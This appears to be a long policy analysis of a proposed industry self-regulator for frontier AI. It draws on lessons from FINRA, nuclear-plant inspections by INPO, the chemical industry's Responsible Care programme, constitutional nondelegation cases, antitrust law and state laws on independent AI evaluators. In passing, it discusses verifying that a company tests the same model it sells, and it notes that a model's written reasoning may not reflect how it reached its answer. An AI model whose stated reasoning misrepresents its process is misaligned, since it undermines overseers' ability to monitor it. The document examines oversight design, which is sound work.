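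Auditing is a better comparison, since four firms check the accounts of most large American companies. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, and officials have since had reason to avoid destroying another large firm. In 2005 the Justice Department let KPMG settle a criminal case over tax shelters instead of taking it to trial. A regulator of AI companies would face the same difficulty if businesses and government agencies relied heavily on the models of a company that broke the rules. It would need penalties well short of a ban, such as fines, a delayed release or closer supervision. It should also employ its own inspectors, as the accounting board does, because peer review among so few firms gives each one a reason to be lenient.

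Financial rules are also easier to check. In the 1990s a Nasdaq dealer had 90 seconds to report a trade, so an investigator could prove a breach by checking how long the report took. AI evaluators do not agree on how well a model must perform on a biology test before it is too dangerous to release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July design paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". They point out that models outgrow benchmarks, that testers often do not report how uncertain their results are, and that systems change after testing. They recommend certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, and labelling early results as provisional.

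Immature tests are a good reason to delay a compulsory pass mark, but a self-regulator could start disciplining companies sooner. It could punish a company for hiding an incident, giving evaluators a different model from the one it sells, or releasing a model before an agreed review had finished. An investigator can establish whether a company did these things without deciding what level of capability is dangerous. Certifying only a company's processes would be too weak, though, for the same reasons that ISO's management standard is too weak. Peer reviewers of accounting firms also concentrated on quality controls, and they approved Andersen's controls.

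In the design paper's boldest proposal, Nguyen and colleagues want a body that takes no money from AI companies to define "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions that serve the public interest, such as the RAND Corporation, would carry out the evaluations. This is stricter than the arrangement at FINRA, where members' fees pay the staff who draft the rules. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that giving outsiders board seats is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest too. They cite the credit-rating agencies as a warning about companies paying those who rate them.

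Separating the jobs is sensible, since the NASD's problems came partly from both running a market and policing it. But the paper does not identify who would supply the non-industry money. Congress has given CAISI little, and charities could stop giving at any time. A compulsory fee set by law, like the one that funds the accounting board, seems more dependable, even if AI companies pay it. Accounting firms refused to fund the special reviews in 2000, which suggests that industry money does less harm than industry's power to withhold it.

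The paper also proposes tying funding to several years of access to models, including those a company uses only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. In finance, the law guarantees both. An AI tester would need to protect its findings more closely than FINRA does, because they could themselves be national security assets, and no FINRA examination has ever produced information of that kind. Early access to every leading company's models would also make the tester a major target for spies. The paper recommends setting rules for classified findings before the first one appears, under which ratings would be public, the developer would receive a confidential report, and officials would receive the secret details. SAFA could draft these rules, but it could not clear its own staff to handle government secrets.

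The greatest difference is that the SEC has legal authority over FINRA and can reject its rules, overturn its penalties and punish it for neglecting its job. No agency would have such authority over SAFA. Steele (2026), a former assistant Treasury secretary, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* that self-regulators could be one piece of AI regulation but "never the entire thing". He also warns against a system that favours a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

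The record in finance supports him on both points. The NASD protected its dealers for years even though the SEC oversaw it, and the accountants' programme, which had no comparable authority behind it, never gave a large firm a failing result. As currently planned, SAFA would resemble the accountants' programme more than FINRA. Congress could change that without creating a large new agency by requiring frontier developers to submit to an approved tester and giving a public body the power to inspect that tester's files.

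## Industry self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers each began policing themselves after a disaster. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, its self-policing programme, in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Neither body had FINRA's legal power to fine members or bar them from the business. INPO still persuaded some utilities to shut plants, while the chemical association went a decade without expelling a member.

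### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

INPO's founders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that their industry had wrongly equated obeying regulations with being safe. INPO therefore looks for weaknesses that a plant can have without breaking any rule.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil drilling and described its inspections in 2011. A team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. Some were permanent INPO staff, and the rest were on loan from utilities other than the one being inspected. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks at the site, where they watched crews at work and in a simulator.

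INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president revealed them to all 26 utility chief executives in a private room. Any chief executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade immediately. About 40% of plants received a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO also watches plants between visits. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO collects data such as each plant's power output and number of incidents, and a utility can compare its own reactors with the rest of the industry.

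A bad INPO grade can raise a utility's insurance premiums as well as embarrass it, because the utilities' shared insurer considers grades when setting prices. INPO had no legal authority to make companies shut plants or delay opening them, but it persuaded some to do so during its first 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The NRC did have legal powers, and *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1991 report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's reports in place of its own inspections.

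INPO's president told the oil spill commission in 2010 that the typical reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and that workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its former level. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed to these improvements, because every utility belonged to it and the NRC inspected the same plants.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's private warnings failed for more than two years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

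In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's two top executives. The inspectors returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, who was defensive, then sent a team to check on progress and met both executives privately. The NRC also criticised the plant's management in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive in November. That month INPO raised the grade to 4.

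The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down on 31 March 1987 after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. The information came from General Electric engineers whom the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, had hired to make its staff more professional. The engineers had told managers first, but nothing had improved. Staff later told Philadelphia Electric's investigators about video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

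The oil spill commission wrote that an INPO rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving one. Insurance did not force a shutdown either, even though the company had arranged in 1984 for its insurer to receive every INPO evaluation.

Before the shutdown, INPO had taken its concerns to the two executives whose management was the problem. It did not brief a committee of the board until August 1987. After giving the plant another rating of 5 that autumn, it asked the company to send Pate's letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. J. L. Everett was still chief executive in February 1988, when he signed the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988), but the company had a new chief executive by the time of a later meeting with the NRC. INPO's letter may have contributed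 to the change, as may the NRC, which was still deciding whether the plant could reopen.

INPO recognised the trouble early, but it needed the NRC to close the plant, and the NRC acted only when whistleblowers came forward. An AI standards body that finds a dangerous weakness could face the same problem if its only contact is the chief executive. Its rules should require it to tell the board, and then a public agency, if the company does not act by a fixed date.

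### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of INPO, Joseph Rees credits self-regulation with transforming nuclear safety. The title refers to the utilities' shared risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

Chemical companies also shared a reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and people who lived far from a plant did not distinguish between companies. Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries the public distrusted.

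The Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet it by using less office paper. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year, and the association did not require outside verification.

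King and Lenox measured the results using the toxic emissions that federal law requires plants to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, then calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant based on its size and type of product. This let them compare the progress of Responsible Care members with that of similar companies outside the programme.

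Members polluted more than similar companies to begin with and then improved more slowly, possibly because membership protected them from criticism. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the general danger that poor performers will join to improve their image and that members will make less effort because they share the benefits of everyone else's.

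The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress is inconclusive. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That test depended on companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. The study provides stronger evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress.

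The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### What outside certification changed

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, answered the criticism by pointing to reforms. It replaced the codes with a single management system and required members to have outside certifiers check their headquarters and plants. Members also had to report performance data, which the association published, according to Quality Digest.

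These changes corrected two obvious weaknesses, but researchers have found little benefit from certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other companies before and after certification became compulsory in 2005, and found no discernible average effect on emissions across 821 plants (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

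The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The figure covers only members, so it is not evidence that they did better than other companies.

The certifiers checked a management system, as ISO auditors do. The auditors hired under the September 2026 AI accord could have the same limited effect unless they also test whether a company's safeguards stop an attacker.

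### Would these conditions hold for AI?

AI companies share a reputation to some extent. After the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6. But AI companies compete more directly than nuclear utilities did. King and Lenox, summarising Rees, note that there were few utilities and that government regulation limited competition between them. An AI company can win customers when a rival's model is late, so INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other members would suit AI companies poorly.

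Safety also had a clearer commercial benefit for utilities than it does for AI companies. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026) that recovering from an emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million even in a simple case (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). AI companies lose money when a model is unreliable, but not necessarily when it could help someone make a pathogen.

SAFA could easily copy INPO's private meeting of chief executives if it had common tests that produced comparable grades. Heavier penalties would matter only if SAFA used them. The chemical association had a policy of removing members that persistently broke its code, but King and Lenox found that it had never done so.

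AI most lacks what Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a regulator that can step in if self-policing fails. CAISI cannot order a developer to fix a model, and the Commerce Department's export powers do not depend on safety tests.

The oil spill commission warned that self-policing should supplement government regulation, not replace it. It gave the example of coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations. Utilities that opposed regulation relied on a voluntary plan, and the federal environmental agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

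The NRC may now be relying too much on INPO. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often and that its chair has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Yet several new reactor companies are reluctant to join INPO. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was "too early" to commit fully before the NRC had explained how it would oversee small reactors. New AI companies could be just as hard to recruit to SAFA, particularly if the government cited it as a reason to do less testing itself.

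Utilities may be more open with inspectors when the results are kept from the public, and AI companies would also worry about revealing weaknesses to attackers. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether problems have been fixed. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO had raised, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Some of those issues may not have broken any regulation, since INPO aims higher than the law requires. An AI standards body could keep dangerous technical details secret and still publish which models it had tested and how long developers took to fix any problems.

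### How AI companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

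The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The scores measure public evidence, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero if it published nothing about doing so.

The scoring was also generous in places. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many because they made no models that produced either. Meta got credit for protecting children through its partnerships, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

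Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.) Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two-thirds of the marks.

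The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. This is a better result than Responsible Care's, but it is weak evidence that the Forum changed anyone's behaviour. Its members were large developers that had all signed in the first round, and they might have published more even without the Forum.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with CAISI. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the other promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and suggest that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months. SAFA's planned standards could include both requirements.

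### Verification by an outside authority

A company's own report would still leave outsiders relying on its word. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that some technical checks need an independent authority to work. For example, secure hardware could produce a signed record of which model a company was running. Outsiders could use it to tell whether the company had tested one version and sold another, but only if they trusted whoever vouched for the signature. If the companies set the standards and vouch for their own signatures, the record adds little to their word. Ansari therefore rates three methods of this kind as unworkable under pure self-regulation.

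Voluntary cooperation looks more promising for letting outsiders read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Companies currently reveal this reasoning in different ways, which makes it hard to legislate, but they could agree on a common approach. However, Ansari cautions that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Ansari's definition of self-regulation excludes industry groups that set up accredited laboratories, independent auditors or a shared system for checking signatures. Such groups could make the three methods workable. The argument is about cryptographic proof, not safety testing in general, but it bears on SAFA's plan to decide who may audit its founders. An auditor would not be meaningfully independent if the founders could also remove it for findings they disliked.

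## Constitutional and antitrust limits on a private AI regulator

American law limits a private regulator according to how much power it has over companies that don't want to obey it. The chemical association never forced a member to do anything, while FINRA can put a broker out of business. SAFA could end up in any of three positions.

As currently planned, SAFA would be a voluntary association that companies could leave. A law could refer to its findings, for example by letting federal agencies buy only models that had passed its tests. A developer could still ignore SAFA, but would lose federal sales. Or Congress could forbid anyone to release a frontier model without SAFA's approval, which would give SAFA power over unwilling companies.

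The Constitution mainly restrains government, so it hardly affects a voluntary standards body with no legal power. Such a body is still fully subject to antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making certain agreements that restrict trade. As a private body gains legal power, the constitutional objections become more serious, but supervision by a public agency can protect it from some antitrust suits.

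### The coal cases and the telephone fund

In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers and the mine workers negotiate minimum wages and maximum hours that would also bind smaller producers. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement the next year in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.*, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private companies power over competitors whose interests often conflicted with theirs.

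Congress tried again, this time putting a federal commission in charge. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and the commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) treats these two decisions as the foundation of the modern rule that the government may use private helpers only under an agency that has authority over them and monitors their work.

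The Court applied the rule again in 2025, in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that helps make service affordable across the country. A private nonprofit projects the fund's needs and the companies' revenue, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set the rate each quarter. The challengers complained that the FCC approved whatever it received. The Court upheld the arrangement because the nonprofit's proposals "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

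That ruling applies nationwide, and it helps anyone designing an AI regulator. The FCC resets its rate as often as Hassabis wanted to revise AI tests. Under the FCC's rules, a proposed rate takes effect after 14 days if the agency does not act. An agency could presumably approve new AI tests on a similar schedule.

However, the FCC also appoints the nonprofit's board and approves its budget, and no agency would do either for SAFA. An arrangement can also satisfy the Court without protecting the public. An agency that approves every test it receives has final legal authority, but it will not notice when the founders write a test that suits their own models.

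### Horse racing and the power to punish

The main dispute over enforcement by a private regulator comes from horse racing. A 2020 law gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power over doping and track safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the FTC had too little control over the Authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to change them.

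This settled the dispute over rules but not the one over punishment. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider its ruling in light of the telephone case (SCOTUSblog, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority*). It also sent back rulings from the Sixth and Eighth Circuits. The Fifth and Sixth have since reached opposite results.

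The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* on 17 December 2025. The states had challenged the whole law before any particular punishment, so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally. The court thought it could operate constitutionally because an administrative judge, and potentially the FTC, can review the Authority's penalties. The FTC could also use its power over the rules to require the Authority to seek permission before bringing a case.

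On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again found the enforcement powers of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority unconstitutional. In a passage quoted by the Daily Racing Form, the court said the Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and go to court without the FTC's approval. Its penalties take effect immediately unless a judge or the FTC pauses them. The court also noted that someone facing a penalty might settle before the FTC reviewed the case.

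The Fifth Circuit's worry about settlements would apply even more to AI. A trainer who wins an appeal can race again next season, but a developer told to hold back a model for two months might give in immediately because a rival could overtake it before the appeal was over. The agency would then have no chance to review the decision.

Both disputes have gone back to the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and two other states filed their petition in May 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026), and the federal government wants the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The petitions were pending when the Congressional Research Service wrote on 8 September. Until the Court rules, it is uncertain whether review after a penalty is enough.

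The Fifth Circuit did reject some of the other objections. It held that Congress may put people with a financial interest in racing in charge of their competitors, at least under this law. That could reassure SAFA's founders somewhat, although the FTC has far more control over racing's rules than any agency would have over SAFA's.

The court also held that the Authority was not part of the government, so its directors did not need to be appointed by the president or another official, as the Constitution requires for federal officers. Berry (2026) takes the opposite view in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. If Berry is right, the companies could not choose the directors of a SAFA with compulsory powers.

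Congress could avoid that problem by having the government choose the board. The body might then count as part of the government, as the Supreme Court found with Amtrak, a passenger railway that Congress created and whose board the government controls. The body could still function, as the accounting oversight board does with members chosen by the SEC. But AI companies that wanted to run their own regulator would not be able to.

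### Alpine's case against FINRA

FINRA had faced few serious constitutional threats before it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) describes *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* as the first successful attack on FINRA's enforcement power. A Harvard Law Review comment of the same title as the case (2024) says that until then, the rule against private delegation could have been described as dead both in the courts and among academics.

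FINRA had accused Alpine of disobeying an earlier disciplinary order and was using an expedited procedure that could have put the firm out of business before the SEC considered the case. The D.C. Circuit temporarily blocked the procedure in July 2023. On 22 November 2024 it ruled 2-1 that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits or the deadline for requesting review had passed.

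FINRA could continue with the hearing itself, because Alpine had not shown that merely taking part would cause it irreparable harm. The court decided only what should happen during the lawsuit and did not resolve Alpine's broader constitutional claims. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025, and challenges to FINRA have continued in the lower courts. *Between Contract and Command* (2026), a law student's article, also discusses limits on FINRA under the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases.

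Losing the power to act before agency review would probably hamper a private AI regulator more than it hampers FINRA, because a dangerous model could spread worldwide before the agency finished its review.

### Frazier's argument about speed

In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law asked in August 2026 whether a FINRA for AI would survive these objections. According to the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier accepts most of the case for private experts. He agrees that the government knows less about AI than the companies do and moves too slowly, and that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run by Washington. But Frazier thinks supporters have overlooked how often private regulators fail and what the Constitution requires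 of them.

In an essay for the Cato Institute that month, Frazier argued that the more power a private body has over unwilling companies, the more government supervision it needs to be constitutional. That supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that companies hoped to avoid by using a private body, so Frazier thinks it threatens the justification for using one.

Frazier proposes dividing the work between private bodies and government. One private body might test models for hacking ability under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another might test for biological dangers under the health department. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum level of testing. Private bodies could write standards, run tests and carry out audits. An agency would either make any decision to punish a developer or block a model, or promptly review it before it took effect.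 Congress would set deadlines for those reviews and decide in advance whether a developer could release a model with extra safeguards during an appeal.

The court decisions support only part of this argument. Frazier overstates how much supervision would slow rulemaking. The Supreme Court accepts quick and even casual approval, and the SEC took only a day over the NASD's 1996 plan. Delay is a problem for punishments, because of *Alpine* and the Fifth Circuit's ruling. But agencies can act quickly when they want to, as the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic showed. A law could give an agency a few days to decide on a temporary hold, with the longer hearing to follow.

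Creating several private bodies would do little to solve the constitutional problem, because courts ask whether an agency controls a particular power. A small body that could block a model by itself would be as vulnerable to a constitutional challenge as a large one. Frazier's proposal to leave compulsory decisions with agencies solves the problem, and would work equally well with a single body.

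Splitting up the testing also makes more work for developers, since the same frontier model may be good at both hacking and biology, and its developer would have to satisfy two testers and two agencies. Frazier admits that developers might look for the most lenient tester and suggests a common minimum standard to limit this. But a health agency is better placed than the SEC to notice a poor biology test.

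A week before the Cato essay, Morgan (2026) made the constitutional objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets. The objection is strongest against a private body that could block a model without a government agency's involvement. Hassabis's plan includes federal oversight, so Congress could probably have written a valid version of it. SAFA's lack of oversight does not matter legally while SAFA is a voluntary association, but it would if Congress made SAFA's decisions binding.

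### What antitrust law allows competitors to agree on

Courts usually accept standards that competitors write together, because buyers benefit from compatible products and test results they can compare. Courts weigh those benefits against any harm to competition. A standards body risks antitrust liability when a member uses it to keep a rival's product off the market.

In 1971 Hydrolevel, a small company that made a safety device for boilers, won an important customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. McDonnell & Miller sent the society a question designed to cast doubt on Hydrolevel's device. The committee's chairman helped word the question and then drafted the society's answer, which implied that the device was unsafe.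 McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the letter to discourage customers from buying it.

In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The volunteers had used the society's name, and the Court thought the society was in the best position to stop them. SAFA would face the same risk of liability whenever an employee of one founder helped to judge another company's model. Recusal rules would protect both SAFA and the developer whose model was being judged.

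Competitors can also abuse a fair voting procedure. In 1980 the association that publishes the National Electrical Code was considering whether to allow plastic pipe for electrical wiring in more buildings. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. The companies argued that because many governments adopt the code, packing the meeting was a kind of lobbying, which is generally exempt from antitrust law.

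The Supreme Court disagreed in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), because companies with a financial interest in the outcome had made the decision inside a private association. The jury had awarded the plastic pipe maker $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. The award covered only sales lost because the code itself influenced buyers, not sales lost because governments adopted it.

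Congress reduced the antitrust penalties for standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC of its work is liable only for actual losses, not triple damages, and courts must weigh the benefits of its standards. To qualify, it must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow fair procedures, offer appeals and work by consensus. ANSI's committee on frontier AI is much closer to meeting these requirements than a body run by three developers. The Act protects only the organisation, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face triple damages for their own conduct.

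SAFA would face the least antitrust risk if it published a method for testing hacking ability and let each developer decide how to respond to the results. An agreement not to release models until they pass is riskier because it limits what customers can buy. A coordinated slowdown would be riskier still, and good intentions would not be enough to defend it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had banned competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe buildings, calling it a "frontal assault" on antitrust law. The companies could argue that a temporary hold on a dangerous model is much narrower than a ban on price competition, and they might win, but no court has tested the argument.

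The antitrust agencies have given the companies little guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. As of early December 2026, neither agency appeared to have said publicly how it would treat joint conditions on the release of AI models. The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. To get one, SAFA would have to describe its rules in detail, which would be useful in itself because it has not yet published any.

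### An example: SAFA asks an outsider to wait

Suppose a developer outside SAFA is about to release an open-weight model in 2027. This is realistic because 李 reports that the first round of evaluations is not expected to cover many open-source developers. SAFA tests a preview version, decides it is dangerously good at hacking, and tells the developer to wait 60 days.

If SAFA is a club, the developer can ignore it, because it never agreed to SAFA's rules and no law requires it to wait before releasing its model. Once the model's files are on the internet, nobody can recall them. SAFA can publish its findings with fairly little legal risk if its tests were careful and its staff had no stake in a competing model. The risk is greater if the founders agree to put pressure on the developer, for instance by refusing to sell it computing power until it gives in. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*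 (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone connections to a Dallas dealer who was not a member, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law. An AI developer treated in the same way could sue the founders for three times what it lost, so it would be unwise for SAFA to use this kind of pressure, even though it is the most effective kind against an outsider.

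Now suppose a federal law lets agencies buy only models that have passed SAFA's tests. The developer can still release its model on the planned day, but cannot sell it to the government. If NIST has examined and adopted SAFA's standard, a constitutional challenge would probably fail. If the law instead refers to whatever SAFA requires at the time, three competitors are deciding who may sell to the government, and the developer can invoke *Carter Coal*. For this reason, federal regulations generally adopt a particular edition of a private standard, so each quarterly revision would need a new approval. The developer could also sue over private customers it lost because of SAFA's verdict, as the plastic pipe maker did.

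If a state law let SAFA warn off competitors and the state did not check its decisions, SAFA's founders could also be exposed to antitrust claims. North Carolina left the regulation of dentistry to a board made up mostly of practising dentists, and the board sent dozens of letters ordering businesses not run by dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law because no state official was actively supervising it.

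Finally, suppose Congress has made SAFA's approval compulsory. If the 60-day hold starts as soon as SAFA announces it, the developer has a good chance of defeating the hold in the Fifth Circuit, and could rely on *Alpine* in the D.C. Circuit. The Sixth Circuit might uphold the law if an agency could review the hold. The hold might expire before any of these courts ruled.

The safer design is for SAFA to send its evidence to an agency, which then has perhaps five days to issue the order in its own name. The developer could challenge that order in court, but could not argue that a private company had issued it. The founders would also face less antitrust risk, because antitrust law largely protects companies that ask the government to act, even when they hope to hurt a competitor. The agency would therefore need its own testers to judge whether a model SAFA reported was dangerous or just inconvenient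 to its founders.

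## Laws that give private AI evaluators a role

None of the laws that American states passed in 2026 lets a private evaluator block an AI model, so they raise few of the constitutional problems that a compulsory SAFA would. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California and Connecticut plan to officially recognize private evaluators but do not require companies to use them, and Virginia ordered a study.

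Outside Illinois, lawmakers have mostly worked with one idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private evaluator that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria.

### How an IVO works

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles payments. It picks an IVO from the state's list and pays for an evaluation. The IVO examines the company's records, tests the agent against the criteria and reports its findings. A good result may help the company win customers or buy insurance, and under some proposals it would also help in court if the agent harmed somebody. The state decides which organisations are competent and independent enough to be IVOs and can remove one that does poor work, much as OSHA does with UL and its competitors, but it does none of the testing itself.

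*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that an IVO's finding should apply only to one version of a system, used for stated purposes, so an updated model would need a new review. It also proposes letting IVOs report that they had too little evidence to decide, so that a company could not improve its result by withholding information. Both rules are sensible, but the first would be expensive for frontier developers, which release new versions every few months.

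Kalkar and colleagues argue that American lawmakers have concentrated on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglected everyday harms, such as those caused by software that screens job applicants. They work for organisations that promote or carry out evaluations, so they have an interest in a wider market. They are probably right that more people will encounter a bad hiring tool than a model that helps build a weapon. But an IVO that checked hiring tools would do nothing to replace CAISI, which works mainly on hacking and weapons.

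### From regulatory markets to state bills

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a similar system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to work out how companies should achieve them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would encourage the regulators to find better and cheaper methods, while the government would monitor their results to stop them from winning customers by being lenient.

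The policy group Fathom has since promoted IVOs to state legislatures, and it sponsored California's main bill. In a Fathom survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the concept. That is weak evidence of public demand, because Fathom was asking about its own proposal and few respondents had probably heard of IVOs before.

The state laws on IVOs leave out two important parts of Clark and Hadfield's plan. Companies do not have to hire an IVO, and the states have not set measurable outcomes. The second omission may be hard to fix because a government can compare regulators by counting car accidents, but it cannot count the AI catastrophes each evaluator prevented.

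### California's evaluators and auditors

California's SB 813 became law in September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a first for the nation in its press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, although Connecticut had passed its pilot in May. The enacted text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing independent verification organizations (IVOs), but sets no deadline for choosing the first one.

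The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for instance over false statements or poor cybersecurity.

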